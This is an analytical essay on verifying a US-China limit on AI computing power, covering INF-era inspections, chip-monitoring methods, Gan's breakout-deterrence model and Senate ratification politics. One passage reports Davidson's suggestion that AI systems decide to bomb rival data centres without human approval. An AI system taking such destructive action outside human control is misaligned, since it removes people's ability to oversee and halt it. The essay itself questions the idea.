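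By 1987 the Soviet Union was offering more inspection than the United States wanted. Its chief negotiator, Yuli Vorontsov, pointed out that the Americans would send inspectors only to the gates of missile plants, while Moscow would let them inside. Some of these offers were probably bluffs, but they forced Washington to consider what Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspection. Critics called the old American position the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet officials inspect a breakfast cereal factory. Less than a month before the signing, verification was the main unsettled issue, and the United States was asking to exclude some of its own sites.

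The final INF Treaty allowed inspectors to check the initial missile counts, watch missiles being destroyed and visit listed sites at short notice. The United States could also keep permanent monitors at a factory in Votkinsk, in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets could do the same at one in Magna, Utah. Votkinsk was difficult to monitor because it made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed but whose first stage was identical to that of the banned SS-20. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage through the closed canister, revealing which missile was inside but little else about it. Soviet officials watched the scanner closely and later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than agreed.

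New leaders, new technology and narrower access for inspectors all contributed to the treaty, though on the Soviet side the new leaders probably mattered most. The Soviet Union had caught up in land-based missiles by about 1970 but refused inspectors for another 16 years, so greater strength was not enough to make it accept them. Gorbachev's foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, later wrote that the refusals had been basically "an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". Inspections threatened the reputations of Soviet generals more than the country's defences, and they helped Gorbachev see what his own arms industry was doing.

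The secrets at Soviet bases had hardly changed since Brezhnev's day, but the people judging the risk had. This somewhat weakens Coe and Vaynman's claim that the trade-off became mild. If the change of people explains why Moscow came to allow inspection, a list of what China's data centres contain isn't enough to tell whether China would accept inspectors. It also matters whether Party leaders or the security services assess the risk.

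The scanner and the narrower access better explain why Washington could accept the treaty. The Pentagon had asked Sandia National Laboratory for ways to monitor factory gates in late 1983, just after the talks collapsed, and Sandia later built a full-size demonstration site. The technology was ready in 1987 because the United States had funded it when there seemed to be no prospect of a deal.

### How inspectors could check a compute limit

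Baker and colleagues say inspectors must confirm that declared chips are doing what their owners say, and that nobody is using undeclared chips for a forbidden project. They propose six largely independent layers of checking: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. They think any one of these, fully built, could verify compliance on its own, but they recommend using several in case one fails.

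| Method | What it can detect | What it reveals | Readiness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production records and chip counts | Missing or diverted chips | Number of chips, owners and locations | Inspectors could start at once | Inspectors, cameras and access to sites |
| Satellite images and outside power data | Large undeclared data centres | Little that a rival can't already see | In use now | Low for states that already have satellites |
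| Declared logs, with some jobs run again | Forbidden training at known sites | Code and data, unless the check is confidential | Needs research and a trusted data centre | Building and guarding that data centre |
| Features inside chips | What each chip has been computing | Potentially everything the chip does | Unsolved security problems | Replacing insecure chips |
| Network devices and power sensors | Work that doesn't match the logs | Depends on how narrowly the devices report | Needs research and testing | Making devices and fitting them to existing chips |
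| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects of any kind | Whatever staff choose to tell | Could start soon | Rewards and protection for informants |

Counting chips is the simplest method. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) advise tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because developers are getting better at training one model across many sites. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared building and install cameras to make sure none were removed.

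Chips could also report their location. A chip would respond to signals from servers around the world, and the delays would show roughly how far it was from each one. This would reveal only the chip's general location, and no inspector would need to enter the building. But each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and a government that extracted the key could make a chip in one country appear to be in another.

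CNAS (2026) recommended location checks to stop smuggling, so the checks might arrive first as an American export control. That would not reassure Chinese officials, who already worry about backdoors in American chips. For a treaty, the United States and China would both have to examine the design, as Soviet experts did when the Americans explained their scanner.

### Checking what the chips do

Counting chips is not enough to verify a limit on training runs. Under "compute accounting", a data centre would log every job, and inspectors would confirm that the logged jobs used nearly all the available computing time. They could do this by rerunning a sample of the jobs on other machines and comparing the results.

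Inspectors could leave very little of a data centre's computing time unexplained. On the assumptions used earlier for 16 H100s, a data centre with 10,000 of them has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty, takes about 281,000 chip-hours, or 4 percent of the total. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 96 percent of each month's chip-hours, and even more if a cheater spread the run over a year.

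Rerunning a company's jobs means handling its code and data. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose rerunning them in a data centre that both countries have checked, using hardware designed only for verification. The machines would report whether the logs were accurate and keep the rest confidential. Scher and Thiergart call such shared computing infrastructure "a tall order".

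They see more promise in limiting the connections between chips. Inspectors might allow 128 chips to exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The group could still send written answers to users, which takes little bandwidth, but it could not efficiently join thousands of other chips in a large training run. The limit would require only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would never need to see the code. Of all the technical methods, it most resembles the scanner at Votkinsk.

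Another proposal would attach a secure processor to each AI chip to record samples of its memory or control which other chips it could exchange data with. The processor would sit in a case that destroyed the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Relying on whistleblowers requires no new technology. After the Gulf War, Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years, and inspectors discovered it only after Saddam's son-in-law defected following a family quarrel. But such defections can't be planned, and Baker and colleagues note that the method depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. It would probably work better in the United States than in China, where informants would have more to fear, so Beijing could reasonably call it lopsided.

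### How ready the methods are

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They based this on pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many small sites and that armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work. Baker and colleagues also expect that determined states could evade the technical layers of verification until researchers make substantial progress.

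Baker and colleagues consider violations that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s working for two months would perform about 10^25 FLOP, ten times the MIRI ceiling. The MIRI draft would also require monitoring any cluster of more than 16 H100s. Methods that work for large projects may therefore be too coarse to verify the strictest proposed treaty.

Scher and Thiergart are optimistic for a different reason, which is that inspectors with more access can often do the job of devices that are not ready. That is probably true, but relying on inspectors makes a deal harder to accept. A treaty signed in 2027 would rely on people walking through data centres and asking to see code, which is the kind of inspection states refuse most often. Each device that engineers finish before then would let negotiators ask for less access.

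### Plan A's 98.5 percent

Plan A depends on the two governments finding and jointly auditing at least 98.5 percent of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the governments would find most of these chips in giant data centres and trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Auditors at the chip factories would make sure that new chips went to monitored sites.

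The estimate assumes that both governments cooperate in the search and that the few companies that design and make AI chips obey them. The plan also assumes that equipment for monitoring after the search could be ready in one to two years, sooner than Harack and colleagues expected. It allows for bad faith by supposing that China hides the other 1.5 percent and uses it to train the most dangerous AI it can. By the plan's calculations, this secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

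The customer records are the weakest part. Smugglers don't leave accurate ones, and the records for chips made in China are under Chinese control. American auditors could watch Chinese factories once the deal began, but for earlier production they would have to compare the records with deliveries of materials and equipment, or with what intelligence agencies already knew.

The figure's importance also depends on the treaty. If a country with 2 million H100s hid 1.5 percent of them, it could use those 30,000 chips to pass the MIRI ceiling in about nine and a half hours. Plan A can tolerate a hidden stock of that size because it relies on the large monitored stock staying far ahead of the hidden one.

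### How far the nuclear comparison goes

AI chips resemble the material for nuclear bombs in that few plants make them and large-scale use is hard to hide. Inspectors could watch the gates of chip factories, as they did at missile factories. Most American data centres belong to private companies and are not on military bases, which should make inspection less dangerous, by Coe and Vaynman's reasoning.

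But unlike a missile, which has one purpose, a chip has thousands. An inspector at Votkinsk who saw an SS-20 had found a violation, whereas one who sees a rack of AI chips may be looking at permitted work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma for states, which want to restrain a technology's military uses without losing valuable civilian ones.

One way to make military limits easier to check is to restrict civilian uses as well. Coe and Vaynman suggest that the powers of the 1920s could have done this for limits on armies by banning all motor vehicles, though the cost to their economies would have been too high. A cap on the total number of chips is a milder version of the same idea.

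A top-end AI chip also fits in a suitcase, whereas an SS-20 missile travelled on a large truck. And inspectors need to examine what AI companies most want to protect. Seeing an American missile did not give a Soviet inspector the missile, but anyone who copies the file containing a model's trained numbers has the whole model. Many of the proposals therefore try to check a computation without showing it to anyone.

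Limits on software research are even harder to verify. Even in 1958, seismographs could detect most of the larger underground nuclear tests, but a researcher who finds a way to train the same model with a third of the computing power produces no comparable signal. The MIRI draft would restrict this research, but satellites and chip counts would not reveal a violation. Inspectors would have to learn of it from the people involved or from spies.

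## How much checking is enough when computing power keeps growing

Inspectors will never find every hidden chip, so a government considering a limit has to decide how much undetected cheating it can tolerate. American officials faced the same question about missiles when they asked the Senate to approve the 1987 INF Treaty.

### Finding a violation in time

Paul Nitze, the former INF negotiator, explained the official standard in a speech that December. The text is in the CIA file *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). Nitze wanted verification that would detect any militarily significant violation in time for the United States to respond. He admitted that the Soviet Union might hide a missile. Only inspections anywhere at any time, which Washington had stopped asking for, offered any hope of ruling that out. But the Soviets could not test a hidden missile,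 train troops to use it or maintain bases for it without American intelligence noticing.

The choice of standard soon mattered in the Senate debate, because the number of Soviet missiles was disputed. Moscow had declared 650 SS-20s. According to a newspaper report, the State Department and the CIA put the number at about 700, while the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated 1,000 to 1,200. Senator Jesse Helms accused Moscow of concealing as many as 300. Caspar Weinberger, a former defence secretary, told Helms he did not know whether the hidden missiles existed, but that any that did would soon become unreliable. Under Nitze's standard, a senator could vote for the treaty without knowing which agency was right, whereas a senator who demanded certain detection would have had to reject it.

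Some conservatives thought even that standard was too generous to Moscow. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that earlier agreements had failed to deter Soviet violations, which were often militarily significant. One of its main examples was the SS-25 missile, which it said broke SALT II. The United States had found out about the SS-25, and Moscow built it anyway. Timely detection is useful only if the government that detects a violation responds to it.

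Nitze's reasoning is harder to apply to AI because a hidden data centre can train models without any visible activity, whereas a hidden missile becomes less dangerous as it ages without tests. And if the world's stock of chips keeps growing during a pause, a secret programme that starts later can move faster.

### What deterrence costs

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how much monitoring a pause would need under these conditions. Gan imagines a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their AI for 36 months but continue safety research, and their computing power keeps doubling every six months. Either may secretly start improving its AI again. If the other finds out within its response window, it restarts too, and the race resumes. If it finds out too late, the cheater has achieved a breakout.

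Gan gives each state the same four payoffs.

| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breakout: the state advances and its rival does not answer | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Race: both advance | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: the state stays paused while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The first number in each calculation is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The second is the value of the outcome if the state survives, which is 1 for survival plus up to 4 for control of advanced AI. A state gets full control after a successful breakout, half if both pause or both race, and none if it waits. The last number is the cost, 0.8 for developing AI or 0.2 for pausing. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both states race.

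Monitoring changes the calculation by making a breakout a gamble. Let *m* be the average number of times per month that monitoring would expose a cheater, and *w* the response window in months. The chance that the cheater escapes is then e^(−mw). It gets 3.2 if it escapes and 1.0 if it does not, so a state complies when

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

Subtracting 1.0 from both sides gives 1.5 ≥ 2.2 × e^(−mw), and taking logarithms gives

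m × w ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383

Gan calls 0.383 the breakout temptation. Dividing it by the time a state has to respond gives the least monitoring that deters cheating, so a state with half as long to respond needs twice as much monitoring.

Each state also has to be willing to pay. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, and Gan assumes that each unit of monitoring costs 27, so neither state will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings per month. An agreement is possible only if the monitoring it needs costs no more than that:

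0.383 / w ≤ 0.0556, so w ≥ 6.89 months

If the window is shorter than 6.89 months, inspectors could still deter cheating, but at least one government would rather race than pay for them.

### Why time runs out

Gan defines the follower's response window as the time it would take to catch up with the paused leader. The leader's own window is a separate assumption, fixed at 12 months. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader's ideas. Copied ideas account for 81 percent of its progress at first, but there is less left to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

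During the pause the gap in ability stays the same, so an observer comparing the two countries' best models would see no change. But the follower has more chips every month, so a secret programme that started later would do its research faster.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Least monitoring that deters (findings per month) | Value of cooperation after paying for it |
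|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0. Cooperation is still worth slightly more at month 18, but less by month 24. The two are equal at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months.

A detection standard fixed at signing can become useless as computing power grows. Inspectors who could reliably find a violation within ten months would be fast enough on the first day, but a year later, a cheater would overtake the leader before the inspectors reported the violation. Negotiators could require faster detection each year, or schedule the pause to end while inspectors can still catch a cheater in time.

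### What moves the date

Gan varies the example in several ways.

| Change | Window needed | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 months | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 months | Never |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 8.89 months | 10.9 |
| Both states do the same safety research | 5.44 months | 25.5 |
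| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.89 months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | 6.89 months | Never |

If monitoring costs half as much, the pause holds until month 31.8. The game no longer applies after that, because a cheater could not catch up before the scheduled restart.

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation more valuable without making a breakout more attractive. In Gan's simulation, the follower normally learns about safety at half the leader's rate. If it did as much safety research as the leader, the chance of catastrophe after a 36-month pause would fall by about a third. Gan applies the same reduction to the 10 percent risk in the cooperation payoff, which raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. That small increase adds more than six months, and matched research would still be worthwhile if checking it raised the cost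 of monitoring by up to 27 percent.

A follower six months behind but with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could begin even with a catch-up time of 4.4 months.

This makes it harder to write a deal that China would accept, since closing the gap in chips is one of the most obvious offers. In the model, a larger stake in the outcome works better than more chips. If the follower expects 55 percent of the control over AI instead of half, the pause lasts until month 25.7, because the follower has more to lose from a breakdown. If it expects 45 percent, the pause lasts only until month 10.8. Washington might therefore do better to offer China a guaranteed share of AI's benefits than to help it build a comparable stock of hardware.

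Plan A closes much of the gap in chips and pauses both countries at about the same level of ability, so a secret advance would immediately put the cheater ahead. Gan therefore asks how large a lead the cheater would need before its rival could no longer recover. If six months of full-speed progress were enough, no agreement would work at the baseline cost. If it took 12 months of such progress, the pause would hold until month 12.4.

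But the stock of chips also grows more slowly during Plan A's pause than Gan assumes. In a supplement to the plan that Forethought cites, the world's stock grows by about 25 to 100 percent a year from 2034 to 2040, whereas in Gan's example it quadruples every year. If the stock grows by about 60 percent a year, the window in Gan's equation for the original six-month follower stays above 6.89 months for more than five years, about as long as Plan A's pause. So the month 18.9 result is a poor forecast of when Plan A would fail.

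### The breakouts that would succeed

The minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating still leaves a cheater with a 68 percent chance of escaping detection until it is too late. On the first day of the pause, monitoring at this level would take an average of 31 months to expose a violation. It deters because a cheater that is caught loses so much that even a one-in-three risk makes cheating unattractive.

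A government might want more protection than that. Even if both states accepted as much monitoring as they were willing to, 51 percent of breakouts at the start would succeed. Reducing that to 10 percent would take about three and a half times that much monitoring. Nitze's standard was stricter, since it required the United States to find a significant violation in time. An administration that told the Senate it would probably miss one would have trouble getting a treaty approved.

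If deterrence works, nobody attempts a breakout and the 68 percent never matters. But deterrence works only if the rival expects the payoffs used in the model. If its leaders trusted their engineers and thought a lone breakout carried a 15 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 20, the breakout payoff would rise from 3.2 to 3.45, and the pause would hold only until about month 11.

### How much depends on the assumptions

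Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and that the other national values are also illustrative. The existence of a deadline is better supported than any particular date for it, because the follower's catch-up time must eventually fall below any fixed minimum if chips keep increasing and everything else stays the same.

The cost of monitoring is one of the most important inputs, and the estimate could be much too high or too low. In the interview by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, put the initial verification hardware at less than $10 billion, with later equipment adding perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each data centre. That is little compared with what America's technology companies spend on computing in a year. But Gan counts only resources, and a government would probably lose more from the secrets that inspectors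 might learn.

Gan also assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm and that everyone believes what it finds. In 1988, American agencies looking at the same country disagreed about whether hundreds of missiles existed. A president with six months to respond to a report might spend much of that time finding out whether it was true.

Even a proven violation may not be decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader. But if the leader restarts on schedule, it is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The response window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is useful, for example because the cheater could attack its rival's computer systems while ahead.

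In Gan's model, greater fear of catastrophe makes a pause more attractive but can also make the threat to punish a violation less credible. When Gan replaces the illustrative risks with the simulation's own, a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. At first, the leader would rather stay paused than answer a breakout by racing, so its threat to restart is not credible. The threat becomes credible after about six months of safety research, and the agreement holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. When a race carries only a 28 percent risk, states gain so little from cooperation that the agreement ends almost immediately.

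Even with enough monitoring to support cooperation, two states that expect each other to cheat will both cheat. A race therefore remains an equilibrium, as in a stag hunt.

### Freezing or cutting the chips

Gan does not examine a pause in which the number of chips also stops growing. But the time a follower needs to catch up depends on growth in computing power, so the same equation gives a rough idea of what a freeze would do. The table shows how long the six-month follower would need to catch up if computing power stopped growing at different points.

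| When computing power stops growing | Catch-up time from then on | Above 6.89 months? |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | About 15.1 months | Yes |
| After 12 months | About 10.4 months | Yes |
| After 24 months | About 6.6 months | No |
| After 24 months, with half of all chips then destroyed | About 8.4 months | Yes |

These figures are inferences from Gan's model, not results in the paper. They suggest that an early freeze would be more useful than a late one. A freeze at the start would hold the window at 15 months indefinitely, but after two years of growth the states would have to destroy chips to bring the window back above the minimum. Halving the stock at that point would lengthen the window by less than two months, because research speed in this model rises only with the square root of computing power. Halving the speed of research would require cutting computing power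 to a quarter.

A freeze has other disadvantages. Developers would have less computing power for safety research, and Beijing would object to preserving the leader's advantage in chips. A secret stock of a given size would also make up a larger share of the world's total than if the declared stock kept growing.

Freezing chips would also do little about better algorithms. Scher and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If researchers kept publishing these gains, a secret programme could use them all, and this would have much of the same effect as Gan's fourfold yearly growth in chips.

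### Software held in reserve

Forethought raises a version of this problem against Plan A. Under the plan, companies may keep researching algorithms but must publish what they find, and an international body decides which techniques are too dangerous to use. The forbidden techniques would accumulate in public, and a state that broke the agreement could use them all almost immediately, in addition to the chips it had gained in the meantime.

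Gan assumes that the follower starts with no such reserve. If stored techniques closed half of the six-month gap at once, the same equation would give a catch-up time of about 8.5 months at the start of the pause instead of 12. After about half a year, the catch-up time would fall below 6.89 months, so the agreement would fail about a year earlier than in Gan's example. A larger reserve could eliminate the window.

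In his essay, Tom Davidson expects growing computing power to make an intelligence explosion much faster. He uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing power makes it about five times as fast. At the rate Plan A adds chips, a process that would have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Inspectors who needed several days to confirm a violation might then be too late. The cheater could also copy its models and research elsewhere before the other side destroyed its data centres.

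A commenter on Forethought's essay doubted the shortest of these times because some steps in research take a fixed amount of time regardless of the number of chips. If an experiment takes a week, researchers must wait a week to use its result. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone could compress a year of progress into a day, but a response that takes months would still be too slow.

Plan A's answer, according to the blogger thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, is mutually assured compute destruction, an arrangement for each side to destroy the other's data centres if the deal fails. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the aim was to return everyone to roughly where they were before the agreement. Destroying the data centres would deal with the extra chips if it worked, but both sides would still know the published algorithms. Plan A's response is that compulsory publication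 would discourage companies from looking for new algorithms, since none of them could profit by keeping a discovery secret. The reserve would then grow more slowly, but it would not stop growing.

Both sides could also read the same publications, so a state that responded quickly to a breakout could use the same techniques. The reserve helps the cheater mainly by making a short head start more valuable.

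Davidson mainly doubts whether the other side would respond at all. In Gan's model the victim answers a breakout by restarting its own programme, which gives it a payoff of 1.0 instead of 0.6. Under Plan A the victim would have to destroy the cheater's data centres knowing that it would lose its own, along with the chip factories and robots that by then make up much of the economy. Davidson suggests letting AI systems decide to bomb the data centres without human approval. That might make the threat more believable, but few governments would sign a treaty that let a machine destroy much of their economy. A state could also use a weapon that can cripple a rival within hours for purposes other than punishing a breakout. The critical essay *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* imagines China destroying everyone's chips because its own economy depends on them less.

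Plan A's estimate that small secret projects would fall far behind is also open to doubt. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges different intuitions about such projects and substantial remaining uncertainty. The estimate also depends on advanced AI continuing to need large numbers of chips.

A reader responding to the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed keeping dangerous algorithms secret, with Chinese officials stationed in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then know about any algorithm that could produce superintelligence on a small number of chips, and each could run it secretly. The agreement would survive only if each government feared the technology enough to refrain even if its rival did not. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, refraining regardless of what the rival does takes more than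 five times as much fear of catastrophe as joining a pause that the rival is known to be keeping.

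## Winning over hawks, legislatures and industry

An American president would need 67 votes in a full Senate to get a treaty limiting AI computing power approved, and neither party is likely to hold that many seats. The companies that make AI chips and models could also spend heavily to oppose it. Earlier presidents got arms treaties through by winning over the people who could have done the most damage, and often had to give them something in return.

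### Why senators trust a hawk's treaty

Most senators cannot judge whether a rival will keep an agreement. The president has better intelligence, so senators try to infer the answer from whether the president is a hawk or a dove. A hawk dislikes cutting defence and would propose a cut only if it looked safe, while a dove might want the cut even if it looked risky.

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, turn this into a model. Suppose a country spends a share *m* of its resources on its military and its rival spends a share *r*. A politician in the first country values the situation at

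(1 − m) + g × m / (m + r)

The first part is what the country has left for everything else. The second is the country's share of whatever the two countries are competing over, multiplied by *g*, the importance the politician attaches to it, which is high for hawks.

In a hypothetical example, a country spends 30 percent of its resources on its military and its rival spends 20 percent. Under a treaty, both would cut this spending by a third, to 20 percent and about 13 percent. If the rival cheats, it stays at 20 percent.

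| Politician | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove (g = 0.8) | 1.18 | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| Senator with the deciding vote (g = 1.25) | 1.45 | 1.55 | 1.43 |
| Hawk (g = 1.8) | 1.78 | 1.88 | 1.70 |

The dove, the hawk and the senator with the deciding vote all like the treaty if the rival keeps it. A dove also gains slightly if the rival cheats, so the senator learns nothing about the rival from a dove's signature. A hawk would lose if the rival cheated, so a hawk who signs must expect the rival to comply.

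A dovish president can win Senate support for a treaty with the help of a senator who understands the subject and doesn't favor disarmament. If that senator endorses the treaty, others will follow. The senator can ask for a concession in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. Kreps and colleagues call this concession the ratification premium.

In the model, a hawkish senator's endorsement persuades other senators even when the president gave something in return for it. They can see how much the president gave, and a modest amount reassures them because a hawk who thought the treaty dangerous would have demanded far more than one who thought it safe but a little too generous.

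### Four treaties and what they cost

Kreps and colleagues test the idea on two pairs of nuclear agreements with Moscow. In each pair, a Republican president signed one and a Democrat signed the other.

| Agreement | President | What the president paid | Result in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon | Weapons he already wanted | 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter | Faster growth in defence spending | No vote |
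| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush | Very little | No votes against |
| New START, 2010 | Obama | About $85 billion for nuclear modernisation | 71–26 |

Richard Nixon promised the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, a new submarine and the B-1 bomber. His adviser Henry Kissinger later called these steps they were "determined to do anyway".

Jimmy Carter had cancelled the B-1 bomber and spoken of eliminating all nuclear weapons, so hawks in both parties distrusted him. His staff hoped that Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator with a reputation for defence expertise, would vouch for the SALT II treaty. Another senator told a reporter that his colleagues needed someone like Nunn because the treaty was "incredibly complicated" and "hurts your head". Nunn wanted defence spending to grow by at least 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while Carter had requested 3 percent. On 12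 December 1979 Carter announced an increase of around 4 percent. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan later that month, and Carter gave up on a Senate vote on the treaty.

Barack Obama expected the Senate to approve New START easily, since it resembled the treaty that senators had approved for Bush with no votes against. He offered $80 billion for modernising nuclear weapons, then about $4 billion more after Republicans gained seats in the 2010 elections. Jon Kyl, the Republican whose support he sought, still refused. Obama kept the funding offer in place and won endorsements from another hawk, Bob Corker, and several former Republican secretaries of state. Ninety percent of Democrats who voted supported the treaty, but only 32 percent of Republicans did.

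Since 1945, the Senate has approved major arms agreements with Moscow more often when Republican presidents signed them. Kreps and colleagues list nine such agreements, nuclear and conventional, that Republicans signed. The Senate approved all nine, never with more than six votes against. It approved four of the six that Democrats signed. With so few treaties, the difference could be due to chance.

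Dovishness was one of several reasons Democratic presidents had to concede more to win senators' votes for their treaties. Relations with Moscow were deteriorating while Carter sought votes, and Russia had invaded Georgia two years before New START. Some senators may have demanded more because they saw Moscow as a greater threat. Others did not want to give Obama a victory, and Kreps and colleagues admit that partisanship and real hawkishness are almost impossible to tell apart. Either would increase the concessions needed to ratify a treaty on AI.

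### The safeguards of 1963

John F. Kennedy also made concessions to win support for the partial test ban. The Joint Chiefs made their support conditional on four safeguards: an aggressive programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere, and better equipment for detecting Soviet tests. Kennedy accepted all four. Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat whose endorsement Kreps and colleagues describe as crucial, then voted for the treaty. The public campaign made opposing the treaty look unrewarding, and the safeguards gave hawks a reason to support it.

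They also limited how much disarmament the treaty achieved. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. The later tests were all underground, which largely stopped the fallout but let the laboratories continue their work.

To win hawks' support for a limit on compute, a president could offer concessions that leave the limit intact, such as money for cyber defence, missile defence or conventional weapons. Hawks might instead ask for a large reserve of chips for the Pentagon or faster research into better algorithms, and either would defeat much of the treaty's purpose. Kreps and colleagues assume that the rival does not object to the extra spending, and Moscow did not object in 1979 or 2010. But Beijing would have good reason to object to a military exemption for AI, because a data centre that runs logistics for an army could also train a forbidden model.

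### Voters react to hawks and doves

Mattes and Weeks (2018) tested for a hawk's advantage among ordinary Americans. In April and May 2017, they asked a representative sample of 1,200 people to imagine a tense dispute with China in the Arctic in 2027, under a fictional President Richards. They randomly varied whether Richards was a hawk or a dove, which party he belonged to, and whether he withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises or left things as they were.

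Making the friendly gesture raised disapproval of a dovish president by 35 percentage points and of a hawkish one by only 12. Mattes and Weeks then told people how China had responded. When China took advantage of the gesture, both presidents lost support, the dove more than the hawk. When China responded with friendship, the hawk gained support and the dove still lost some.

*Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) gives two reasons why voters respond better to conciliation by a hawk than by a dove. Voters are more confident that conciliation is wise when a hawk pursues it, and they start to see the hawk as a moderate.

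Even the hawkish president lost support at first, so a president cannot count on being popular for making peace. The scenario also involved a one-sided withdrawal, the kind of step Americans liked least in the test-ban polls, so a matched limit would probably reduce support for either type of president less than these figures suggest. The experiment varied only the president's reputation, whereas real hawks also have allies who may feel betrayed.

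Hawks have a harder time winning people over abroad. In two survey experiments in 2021, American adults read about a Russian leader who was closing military bases in the Arctic. When the United States was stronger there and Russia closed one base, about 30 percent wanted to close American bases in return if the leader was a hawk. Support was 16 points higher if he was a dove, because people found the dove more sincere. Closing more bases did not clearly narrow the gap. When the United States was weaker and Russia closed only one base, few people wanted to close American bases in return for either kind of leader.

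If Chinese leaders think like this, Donald Trump could sell a compute limit to Americans more easily than a Democrat, but he would have more trouble convincing Beijing that he meant it. China is also the weaker side in chips and might be slow to respond to a small gesture from anyone.

### Reagan and the INF treaty

Ronald Reagan was a hawk who turned to arms control, while Mikhail Gorbachev was a dove from the start, and his policy could work without surprising anyone. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien, 2025) attributes the difference to elections. A democratic leader has to persuade voters who know less about the rival, so it helps to be a hawk. Autocrats don't face those voters, and the officials who can remove them usually know the facts already, so what matters most is whether the leader wants an agreement.

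Gorbachev did value Reagan's reputation. In July 1986 Nixon visited him and advised him to deal with Reagan instead of waiting for a softer successor. After Reagan died, Gorbachev wrote that Reagan's most important quality was that he "had the trust of the American people". This is hard to reconcile with the experiments, in which participants saw foreign hawks as insincere. Perhaps leaders care more than the public does about whether the other side can deliver what it promises.

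The Senate fight over the INF Treaty fits Goldfien's argument quite well. Days before the signing, one conservative activist called Reagan a "useful idiot for Soviet propaganda", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Hit Reagan on Treaty*. Four of the six Republicans running for president opposed the treaty, but the two leading candidates, George Bush and Bob Dole, came to support it. An opinion article, the Los Angeles Times' *GOP*, estimated that Bush and Dole together had the support of roughly 65 to 75 percent of Republican voters. The treaty's conservative opponents had no hawk better known than Reagan to rally behind.

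Jesse Helms, a Republican senator from North Carolina, led the opposition to the INF Treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Conservatives Rebuffed in Senate as Bid to Amend INF Treaty Text Fails* reported that opponents tried ten times to change the text, and none of their amendments won more than 26 votes. Helms told reporters, "I would admit that I am licked." On 27 May 1988 the Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5, with four Republicans and one Democrat voting against it.

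Reagan still had to make a concession to get the INF Treaty through the Senate, but he made it to Democrats. His administration had tried to reinterpret the 1972 treaty on missile defences so that it could test his Strategic Defense Initiative. Democrats insisted on a provision that no president could change the Senate's understanding of a treaty without its approval. Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5* describes this concession as necessary to complete the vote before Reagan's summit in Moscow. Senators also delayed the debate until Secretary of State George Shultz had returned to Geneva to settle questions about inspection.

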